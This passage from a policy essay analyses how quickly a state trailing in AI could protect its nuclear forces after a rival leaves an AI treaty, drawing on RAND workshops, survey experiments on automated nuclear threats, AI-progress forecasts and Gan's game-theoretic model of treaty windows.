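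Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). If a state left an AI treaty under these conditions, its nuclear rivals could deploy every warhead they had without breaking any agreement.

### How quickly a trailing state could respond

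A trailing state's options depend on how much time it has, so the table sorts them by how long they take. Some of the examples involve conventional forces or come from much earlier crises, so they show only roughly how long each option would take.

| Time needed | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Days or weeks | Raise alert and load stored warheads | China has a six-stage alert sequence, and crews can probably attach warheads at the new silo fields |
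| Days or weeks | Disperse launchers or bombers | In the 1962 Cuban crisis, the United States moved about 180 bombers to more than 30 airfields within days |
| Days or weeks | Send submarines to sea | France reportedly had three of its four at sea within about a month of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine |
| Days or weeks | Delegate launch authority | New British prime ministers write their letters to submarine commanders soon after taking office |
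| Months | Build decoys | Serbia used many crude ones during NATO's 78-day air campaign in 1999 |
| Months | Conceal launchers | China covered more than 30 silos within two months in 2024; Pimpale estimates months for netting over a few hundred miles of road |
| Months | Put more warheads on existing missiles | A submarine has to return to port first, and American patrols last two to three months |
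| Years | Build silos | China started its three fields in 2020 and was still working on them in 2026 |
| Years | Build submarines | Britain's Dreadnought class will have taken about 15 years |
| Years | Develop new delivery systems | Russia was still testing Poseidon ten years after the slide appeared |

China's first step would be the most important because so few of its warheads are on missiles. Special units would move warheads by road and rail from storage to the missile brigades. China is digging tunnels at the Yumen silo field and has finished others at Hami. If it keeps warheads in them, it could load the missiles sooner. Kristensen and colleagues expect any nuclear attack on China to follow a period of rising tension, which would leave time to move the warheads and load the missiles. An open exit from an AI treaty would probably provide that warning. But a leader with good satellite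 tracking might see the warhead convoys and take them for preparations to attack.

Adding warheads to existing missiles is quicker than building new missiles but does less to protect the arsenal. China has about 28 launchers for the DF-41, a truck-mounted missile that can probably carry up to three warheads. Going from one warhead to three on each missile would add 56 warheads without making the trucks harder to find. The trucks that survived an attack could do more damage, but China would lose three warheads instead of one with each truck destroyed.

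A state that received 12 months' notice of an exit could therefore take most of the quicker measures before its rival resumed training. It could not finish a new submarine or silo field in that time, or even by the end of the 11-month lead that might follow. It would have to start building those while the treaty was still in force, and its partners might see that as a sign that it planned to leave.

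### What the RAND workshops concluded about perception

These examples show what governments do once they think their weapons are vulnerable, but they might think so even when it is not true. In May and June 2017, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held three workshops on how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. The workshops had 16, 19 and 15 participants, including AI researchers, nuclear specialists and officials.

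Geist and Lohn, who reported the results, concluded that AI's effect depends at least as much on what adversaries think it can do as on what it can do. A system for tracking a rival's launchers is destabilizing if the rival believes it works, even if it doesn't. They added that a system that almost works might be more dangerous than one that works.

The participants disagreed about whether AI could track all of a state's launchers. At the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks (AI systems that learn to produce convincing fakes), thought that states could always fool the AI. At the third workshop, officials and researchers who considered how to stop such a system suggested attacking its sensors and communications instead of the AI.

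The conclusion about perception is plausible, and the Soviet response to SDI fits it. But the workshops were small discussions among invited experts, many of them RAND staff, and nobody measured how a government's beliefs changed its behavior. They also took place before modern language models existed. Geist and Lohn set aside superintelligence because they thought it would transform the world so completely that it had little relevance to nuclear war, but hopes for a decisive lead mostly rest on superintelligence.

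### An experiment on automated nuclear threats

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested how people respond to one extreme measure, a computer that launches nuclear weapons without a human decision. A nuclear threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal. They expected automation to make such threats more credible, because a computer would launch regardless of the consequences unless someone programmed it to consider them.

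In one experiment, British participants read a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or aircraft against its troops there. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, Russia has switched on an AI system that will launch automatically if its sensors detect a NATO attack. Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons and said whether Britain should join a NATO attack despite the threat.

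In two of the three studies, members of the public each read only one version. The third study, of members of parliament, was much smaller, so each MP read both versions in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the estimated chance that Russia carries it out | Up 12 points | Up | None (about 39 percent either way) |
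| On support for defying it | Down | Slightly down, not statistically significant | Down about 9 points |
| On the estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Up 13 points | Up | No significant change |

In the first study, 20 percent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 percent for the ordinary one. The second study's milder wording omitted the statement that a computer would make the final decision. That may be why the automated threat's effect on support for defiance was too small to distinguish from chance.

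The MPs' answers are harder to interpret. The MPs thought Russia was equally likely to carry out either threat, but they were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a machine was in charge, or may have thought that voters would more readily forgive them for backing down.

The MPs' result is also statistically weak. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time, but a strict correction for testing all three outcomes in the table raises that figure to about 6 percent, above the usual 5 percent cutoff. The MPs also read both versions, so they could probably guess what the experiment was testing.

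Answering a survey is also very different from deciding during a crisis. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on, but a real government would have doubts. Most importantly for an AI lead, Russia uses automation in the scenario to help it keep conquered territory, whereas a trailing state would want to guarantee retaliation after an attack on itself, a threat people already find easier to believe. Schwartz and Horowitz think automation might help a state without a secure second-strike force, but they did not test that.

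Even so, the experiment shows why a government might be tempted to automate its nuclear threats. It also suggests that such threats often fail. In the first public study, between 42 and 47 percent of people supported defying Russia, depending on the version they read. America, China, Britain and France have each made some public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not.

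### Would rivals sabotage a sprint?

A trailing state could also try to stop the leader's AI project instead of protecting its own weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would sabotage any bid for AI dominance with covert cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centers. They think this threat already restrains the leading AI powers, and they call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

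The historical examples are weak support. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, but neither attack happened.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney divides the claim into three steps and estimates the probability of each. He sees a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that China would act against American AI projects strongly enough to delay them by six months. If that happened, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The combined probability of all three steps is about 25 percent.

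The estimates are personal judgments, and the result is sensitive to them. Lowering each by ten points gives a total of 15 percent, while raising each by ten points gives 39 percent. Still, Delaney's steps show where the argument could fail.

One of his objections is that an AI project has no obvious point at which it becomes intolerable. A state can add chips a few at a time, so its rivals may never find a good moment to act. A treaty would largely remove this problem, because notice of withdrawal or a training run above the agreed limit would give rivals a clear event to respond to. Sabotage is therefore more likely after an exit than in today's race, particularly if the treaty authorizes it, as MIRI's draft does.

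Secure nuclear forces also reduce the need for sabotage. Delaney lists the difficulty of defeating nuclear retaliation as the main reason China might not expect to lose its power. A state that trusts its submarines can tolerate a rival's AI lead for a while, but if it expects to lose its deterrent, it has much more reason to attack the rival's data centers before that happens.

### Would anyone believe a nuclear threat against a sprint?

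A trailing state might threaten to start a nuclear war unless the leader stops training. Suppose, as in the earlier crisis example, that each side would lose 100 points in a nuclear war. Suppose also that the trailing state would lose 50 points if it fell under the leader's control, and that it sees a 30 percent chance of this if the leader keeps training. Its expected loss from letting the training continue is 15 points, far less than the 100 it would lose in a war, so the leader has good reason to think a direct threat is a bluff.

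The rival could rationally accept a 10 percent risk of war to stop the sprint, however, because its expected loss would be only 10. It could put forces on alert or sabotage a data center and let the danger build. The leader should take those steps more seriously than a promise to launch. Delaney likewise expects a rival to begin with cyber attacks and small-scale sabotage, which would show the leader that the rival was serious and leave time to negotiate.

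The record of nuclear threats is mixed. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-held Kashmir, apparently hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, and India fought back. But Schwartz and Horowitz also report that American intelligence at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 percent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. American officials took that threat seriously because Russia was already fighting a war there at great cost. A state that made a nuclear threat over an AI training run would not already be fighting a comparable war over it.

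China would have particular trouble making such a threat, because it has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" that led to nothing. A Chinese threat would be easier to believe if the state leading in AI used it against China's nuclear forces. Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if a conventional attack hits its nuclear forces, and the Pentagon thinks a serious attack on Chinese command systems could also lead China to use them.

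Threats are also hard to time. Before the leader resumes training, a rival only has to persuade it to leave things as they are. Afterward, the rival has to make it give something up publicly, which most scholars agree is harder. But an extreme threat is least believable early in the sprint, when the danger to the rival is still speculative. By the time the danger is obvious, the leader may be able to destroy many of the rival's weapons and so have less to fear. The notice period is probably the best time for a warning, and threats of sabotage are more believable then than threats of nuclear attack.

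### The price of staying ready

Most measures that make retaliation more certain also make an unintended nuclear war more likely. Launch on warning is the clearest case, because a state that launches before any warhead lands may be responding to a false alarm. In 1983, Soviet satellites that had entered service only about a year earlier gave a false warning of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning a computer error and did not report it as an attack. A state that rushed a warning system into service because of a rival's AI lead would rely on equally untested equipment.

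The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that AI could shorten the time leaders have to decide, and that people under pressure tend to trust a machine over their own judgment. An officer in Petrov's position might then accept the computer's warning. Schwartz and Horowitz compare full automation, which would remove the officer altogether, to the 2010 "flash crash," when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes. The market recovered from those losses, but the destruction of a city could not be reversed.

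Whether higher alert is worth the risk depends on how long it lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adopting launch on warning lowers the chance of a disarming first strike from 2 percent to 1 percent over the whole period of danger, but adds a 0.2 percent chance of accidental war each month. Over two months, the added risk of accidental war is 0.4 percent, less than the 1 percentage point drop in the risk of attack, so the state is safer. Over an 11-month lead, the added risk is about 2.2 percent, and the state is less safe.

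Putting nuclear forces on alert can also provoke the attack it is meant to deter. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and China has about 300 launchers for it but only around 100 nuclear warheads. If China dispersed the launchers to protect them, the United States could not easily tell which were nuclear. Kristensen and colleagues warn that preparing to fire a conventional DF-26 could be mistaken for preparing a nuclear launch and lead an enemy to strike first. Delegating launch authority adds the risk of an unauthorized launch.

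A larger and better-protected force could make leaders calmer. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that China's government might be less likely to overreact if it worried less about losing its weapons. Submarines at sea are the best example of such a force, since they can survive without firing quickly. But submarines take years to build, so a state that learned of a secret sprint too late could only send out the submarines and missile trucks it already had. If it did not trust them to survive, the only protection it could still arrange in time might be launch on warning and delegating launch authority, which can be ordered in minutes.

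## Forecasts of how fast an AI lead could become a fielded threat

How long a trailing state has to protect its arsenal depends on how quickly the leader can turn better AI into working weapons. Forecasts range from months to many years, partly because some estimate only the pace of AI progress and others estimate how long it takes to build hardware.

### From better AI to a usable weapon

Suppose a state's new AI can help it track a rival's missile trucks. Researchers, human or artificial, still have to find a method that works, and engineers have to turn it into a design. The military then has to test the design, build enough copies, launch them into orbit and train people to use them. Finally, the state's leaders have to trust the system enough to risk their own cities on it.

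AI can speed up research and design the most, because they consist mainly of thinking. It can help with testing by choosing the most informative experiments and simulating others. It helps less with production, which needs a factory. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, puts the lead time for a new high-tech factory at one to three years, not counting permits. Their fastest example, Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, took ten months. If a weapon needed a new factory, building the factory could therefore take most of the 11-month lead in the earlier example of an American exit.

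Institutions may take even longer to adapt. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that even if the technology changed overnight, a state would need much longer to test it, rewrite its military doctrine and rehearse an attack with thousands of steps.

### Why faster thinking is not enough

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits how fast the whole job can go. If a development program needs W years of thinking and P years of other work, and AI does the thinking s times faster, the program takes W/s + P years. A ten-year program with six years of thinking would take 6/100 + 4 years, or 4.06 years, if AI did the thinking 100 times faster. Infinitely fast AI would save only about three more weeks.

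The table breaks this program into steps, using invented numbers, and shows what would have to change for it to take months.

| Months needed | Today | Thinking 100 times faster | Crash program as well | Crash program with existing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research, design and software | 72 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Testing | 12 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Building a factory | 18 | 18 | 10 | 0 |
| Production and launch | 12 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
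| Training and rehearsal | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 120 | 48.7 | 22.7 | 6.7 |

Even a crash program that matches Tesla's construction record takes nearly two years. That time falls to months only if the state can use satellites, radars or computers it already has.

Faster thinking alone could cut a ten-year program to six months only if thinking took up about 96 percent of the ten years. That might be true of a cyber weapon or of software that analyzes satellite images, but not of a constellation of interceptors.

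A state could also overlap the steps, for example by building the factory before testing is finished, at the risk of mass-producing something that doesn't work. Or it could do the slow physical work first. A treaty that limits only AI training would not stop a state from launching ordinary radar satellites for years, then leaving the treaty and using its new AI to supply the software the satellites lacked. The lead would then only have to cover the last column of the table.

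### Can thinking replace experiments?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much faster progress than Amdahl's law suggests. They think that once AI can do nearly all the thinking that human researchers do, the world will probably see a century of technological progress in a decade. Their main argument is that AI research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent.

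If these forecasts are right, a rival 11 months behind in technology would be about nine years behind at the ordinary pace of progress. The Soviet Union needed only four years to end the American nuclear monopoly.

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that extra thinking can partly substitute for physical work, since researchers with more time to think can design better experiments and get more out of old data. In their adjusted model, research effort equals C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is physical labor and equipment, and the speed of progress rises with the 0.75 power of effort. Multiplying C by 100 while P stays the same makes progress about 11 times faster at first. Under Amdahl's law, which assumes no such substitution, the same increase would make a program that was 70 percent thinking go only 3.3 times faster.

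MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a less favorable model, in which a growing share of progress has to wait for experiments that researchers can only do one after another. In that model, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort makes progress about 13 times faster, and they concede that their case is then no longer clear. They also allow that progress might not speed up until a few years after research effort increases, a delay that could outlast an 11-month lead.

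They also argue that technology as a whole can advance quickly even if some fields stand still, because overall progress is an average. This does not carry over to weapons. A disarming first strike needs submarine tracking, launcher tracking, accurate missiles and probably missile defense at the same time, so it has to wait for the slowest of these, and great progress in a field like mathematics would not make up for a lack of factories to build them.

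MacAskill and Moorhouse expect production to speed up eventually, once robots can build factories that build more robots. In one of their examples, the stock of automated factories grows by 75 percent every two years. At that rate, it would grow by only about 29 percent in 11 months, so such a boom would matter much more for a lead that lasted many years. They think growth could eventually become far faster.

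### What AI can do in research so far

AI has improved fastest at research that takes place on a computer. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse reported that the best systems matched human experts on machine-learning problems with time limits of up to about four hours. They also cited an estimate from METR, which tests AI models, that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. If that pace continued, an 11-month lead would let the leader's AI complete tasks about 14 times as long as its rival's could. At the seven-month pace, the tasks would be three times as long.

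These measurements are weaker evidence about weapons research. The test problems are self-contained and give quick feedback, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, while real researchers have to choose what to work on, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for an experiment. A team working on submarine detection might wait months for a ship.

Pimpale adds that current AI is poor at reasoning about physical objects. He blames a shortage of training data, since people rarely write down everyday physical reasoning, and expects companies to fix this once doing so becomes valuable. In a shorter June 2026 article, he notes that Anthropic is already training its models in electrical engineering. That would help with design but would not shorten a flight test.

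AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows how much AI can speed up research when it has good data. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimenters would have needed 80 years to match what it did in one. But AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades working out, and nobody has comparable data on a rival's warhead decoys or its submarines in wartime. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that rivals have strong reasons to hide such data, and that they could add misleading features to their missile tests to corrupt what the other side's AI learns.

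### How long the whole path might take

Pimpale gives the most detailed forecast that extends to fielded weapons. He estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would take two to five years to build what it needed for a disarming first strike. He places this between 2032 and 2038 and does not assume superintelligence. In his scenario, AI does most programming and nearly all routine office work, but people still run experiments and handle the tasks they do better than AI. He cites Amdahl's law as a limit on how much AI could speed up development.

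Pimpale does not say how large a "sufficient" lead is. If both sides kept advancing at the same speed, a rival 11 months behind would match the leader's starting AI after 11 months. The leader's program would take two to five years, so the rival would have the remaining 13 to 49 months to use that AI to design decoys and find flaws in its own networks. Pimpale's forecast therefore fits a lead of several years much better than one of several months, unless the lead grows. He thinks it might, because better AI helps a country build still better AI.

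*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* starts from more powerful AI but reaches a more cautious conclusion about China. It predicts that self-improving AI will put the United States years, decades or even centuries ahead in military research, but argues that the United States probably still could not build the necessary systems before China strengthened its forces. As long as the United States was unsure that a strike would work, China could use the extra time to build better defenses, and repeat this until AI progress slowed.

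The essay is more pessimistic about nuclear states that lack advanced AI. Russia could not make good use of the time its arsenal gave it, so its economy might decline until its government fell, as the Soviet Union's did. Smaller nuclear powers have fewer weapons and depend more on trade, which makes them easier to disarm or pressure. This danger is plausible over decades, but it has little bearing on an 11-month lead, because Russia already has a large arsenal and economic decline takes time.

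Two earlier works did much to popularize the idea of a rapid takeover. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be militarily decisive, even against a state with nuclear weapons. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year.

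*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarizes forecasts by Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, of the time between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The forecasts now range widely, with medians from 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The group has also proposed *Plan A*, an agreement in which the United States and China pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

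The 9 to 18 months cover only the growth of AI capability. If a state then needed two years to build and deploy hardware, the whole process would take about three years.

### The case that armies will adopt AI slowly

Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, doubts that better AI leads directly to military power. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025), she argues that AI is more like electricity than a nuclear weapon, a general technology that becomes useful in war only when an army builds it into something else. She criticizes the assumption that a state that develops superintelligent AI will also adopt it effectively in its armed forces. She also cites Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who expect AI to help armies most with planning and logistics and not to replace human judgment in combat.

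Lonergan adds that even the engineers who build an AI model often cannot tell why it produced a given answer. This is a serious problem in a tool used to locate every enemy submarine, though a general might accept it in one that schedules repairs.

Her argument is a good reason to count adoption as a separate step, but she does not estimate how long it takes. She focuses mainly on today's technology, though she suggests that many of her points could apply to later systems. Much more capable AI could write the training manuals and help redesign the procedures that now slow adoption. Cyber units already work mostly with software, so they could probably adopt a better model much sooner than a submarine fleet.

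### Gan's model of a shrinking window

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how short a lead would have to be, or how old an agreement, for cooperation to break down. In his model, two countries pause AI development while their supply of chips keeps growing. A country that secretly resumes late in the pause has more chips than one that resumes early, so it advances faster and leaves the other country less time to respond, which Gan calls a shorter response window.

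In the main example, the follower is six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch a leader that stood still, because 81 percent of its early progress comes from learning what the leader already knows, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. If the follower starts cheating one year into the pause, it needs only 8.6 months. If it starts after two years, it needs 5.7 months.

Gan then works out how long the window must be for cooperation to last. Each country gets 2.5 points if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time, and 1 if both race. Inspectors find a cheater at a rate of m times a month, so the chance that they find it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if

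mw ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1) / (2.5 − 1)] = 0.383

Monitoring at rate m takes 27m points from each country. Neither will give up more than the 1.5 points it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by this maximum gives a critical window of 6.89 months. The follower's window falls below this length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, monitoring good enough to prevent cheating would take more points from each country than it gains from the agreement.

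Gan needs a separate assumption for cheating by the leader, because the leader is already ahead. In the main example, he assumes that the time available to respond is 12 months. He later replaces this with an assumption about how much progress would be decisive, measured in months of AI development at full speed. The table shows the result for two countries with equal capability.

| Progress that would be decisive | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
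|---|---|
| 6 months at full speed | Never |
| 9 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 22.8 |

Gan assumes the 12-month figure and does not derive it from anything about weapons. He also chose the payoffs and monitoring cost that produce the critical window of 6.89 months. Halving the monitoring cost cuts that window to 3.45 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and control, and he does not present his dates as estimates of how long a treaty would last.

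The model does not include nuclear forces. Gan mentions nuclear arms control only as a precedent for inspections and timely responses. In the model, a successful cheater gets all the "strategic control," which is worth four times as much as survival without it, and the loser cannot retaliate.

Adding a simple form of nuclear deterrence changes Gan's result considerably. If the loser's surviving weapons let it keep a tenth of the strategic control and everything else stays the same, the payoff from cheating falls from 3.2 to 2.88 and the critical window from 6.89 months to about 4.1. If the loser could keep a quarter, the payoff from cheating would be 2.4, less than the 2.5 from cooperating, so neither side would want to cheat even without inspectors. The fractions are invented, but they show how much Gan's critical window depends on whether an AI lead can defeat retaliation.

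The model also leaves out the time needed for testing, building factories and deployment, because its full-speed period ends when AI surpasses human scientists. Twelve months might be enough for a decisive cyber attack, if one is possible, but it looks too short for anything that needs thousands of new satellites.

### The speed of the threat against the speed of adaptation

Winter-Levy proposed a simpler test to 80,000 Hours, comparing how fast AI progress becomes a military advantage with how fast the threatened state adapts. If the state adapts more slowly, it faces a window of vulnerability. This could happen because AI advances very quickly, or because a slow bureaucracy fails to respond to gradual progress.

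Rivals would see a country filling the ocean with sensors or building a missile shield, and they would have time to respond. But they might get no warning of better software for analyzing existing data.

Suppose that three months after leaving the treaty, the leader has software that can locate most of a rival's missile trucks. If the rival learns of this in month nine and needs a month to disperse the trucks, it is vulnerable for seven months. Now suppose the leader needs a new satellite network that takes 36 months to build. If the rival notices the launches in month 12 and takes a year to prepare, it is ready a year before the network is.

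The table applies the test to tracking, missile defense and cyber attack. The two-to-four-year and two-to-five-year figures come from Pimpale. The times for software are rough judgments because nobody has measured them.

| Threat | Time to field it | What the rival might notice | Possible responses | Who is probably faster during an 11-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking launchers with existing satellites | Weeks or months | Almost nothing | Disperse trucks in days or weeks; add decoys and netting in months | The leader, unless the rival acts on the exit itself |
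| Tracking launchers with a new satellite network | Years | Launches, but perhaps not their purpose | The same | The rival |
| Tracking submarines with satellites and drones | 2–4 years | Launches and perhaps drones | Send submarines to sea in weeks; guard home waters | The rival |
| Better software for existing missile defenses | Months | Little | Add decoys or warheads in months | The leader, but with too few interceptors to stop a large attack |
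| Thousands of new interceptors | 2–5 years; a decade or more for an orbiting layer, according to the American Physical Society panel | Factories and launches | Add decoys or warheads in months; build new missiles in years | The rival |
| Cyber attack on command systems | Days to months | Nothing, unless it finds the intruder | Disconnect networks and prepare backup orders in weeks or months | The leader, unless the rival has prepared |

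An AI lead of a few months is therefore most dangerous in areas where the leader needs only software. The rival is also least likely to see the threat coming in those areas. Even there, software cannot make up for missing sensors or interceptors.

A rival may also find it hard to tell what a leader is building. Pimpale suggests that a leader might disguise a military constellation as a civilian project, such as data centers in orbit. The rival would see the satellites but might not respond, though a leak could ruin the plan.

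A leader might prefer to build in the open because, Pimpale thinks, a rival that saw it could not retaliate might give in without a war. But building in the open also gives the rival the most time to respond, and he accepts that preserving the ability to retaliate tends to be much easier than defending against retaliation. He still expects the leader to win the race of countermeasures. That is more plausible for software than for hardware, because an attacker can update a program overnight but may need years to replace a satellite.

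Leaving a treaty openly, unlike cheating in secret, warns rivals and so removes some of the benefit of progress they can't see. A rival can disperse its forces as soon as it receives notice, without having to detect the breakthrough. If it waits for proof, it might act too late.

### The time it takes to become confident

Before attacking, the leader would also need evidence that its system worked. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the true success rate is at least r takes ln(0.05)/ln(r) tests, if every test succeeds. That is 29 tests for 90 percent and about 300 for 99 percent. An attacker without missile defenses, which needed a rate of 99.95 percent against 200 weapons in the earlier example, would have to run about 6,000.

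Software may be able to go through this many tests, since a tracking program could make thousands of predictions about missile trucks in a few weeks and compare them with later images. Missile defense is much harder to test. At the American pace of 20 tests in 25 years, 29 tests would take 36 years, though a crash program could test far more often.

Even thousands of successful predictions would not show that the program can find every truck, because it can check its guesses only against trucks that some sensor eventually saw. A truck that stayed in a tunnel throughout would not be counted as a miss. The leader could practice against its own trucks, but they might not be hidden the way the rival's are.

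More testing would make leaders more confident, but each month of tests uses up part of the lead and gives the rival more time to move its weapons. A state that feared losing its advantage might therefore attack on weaker evidence than it would otherwise accept.
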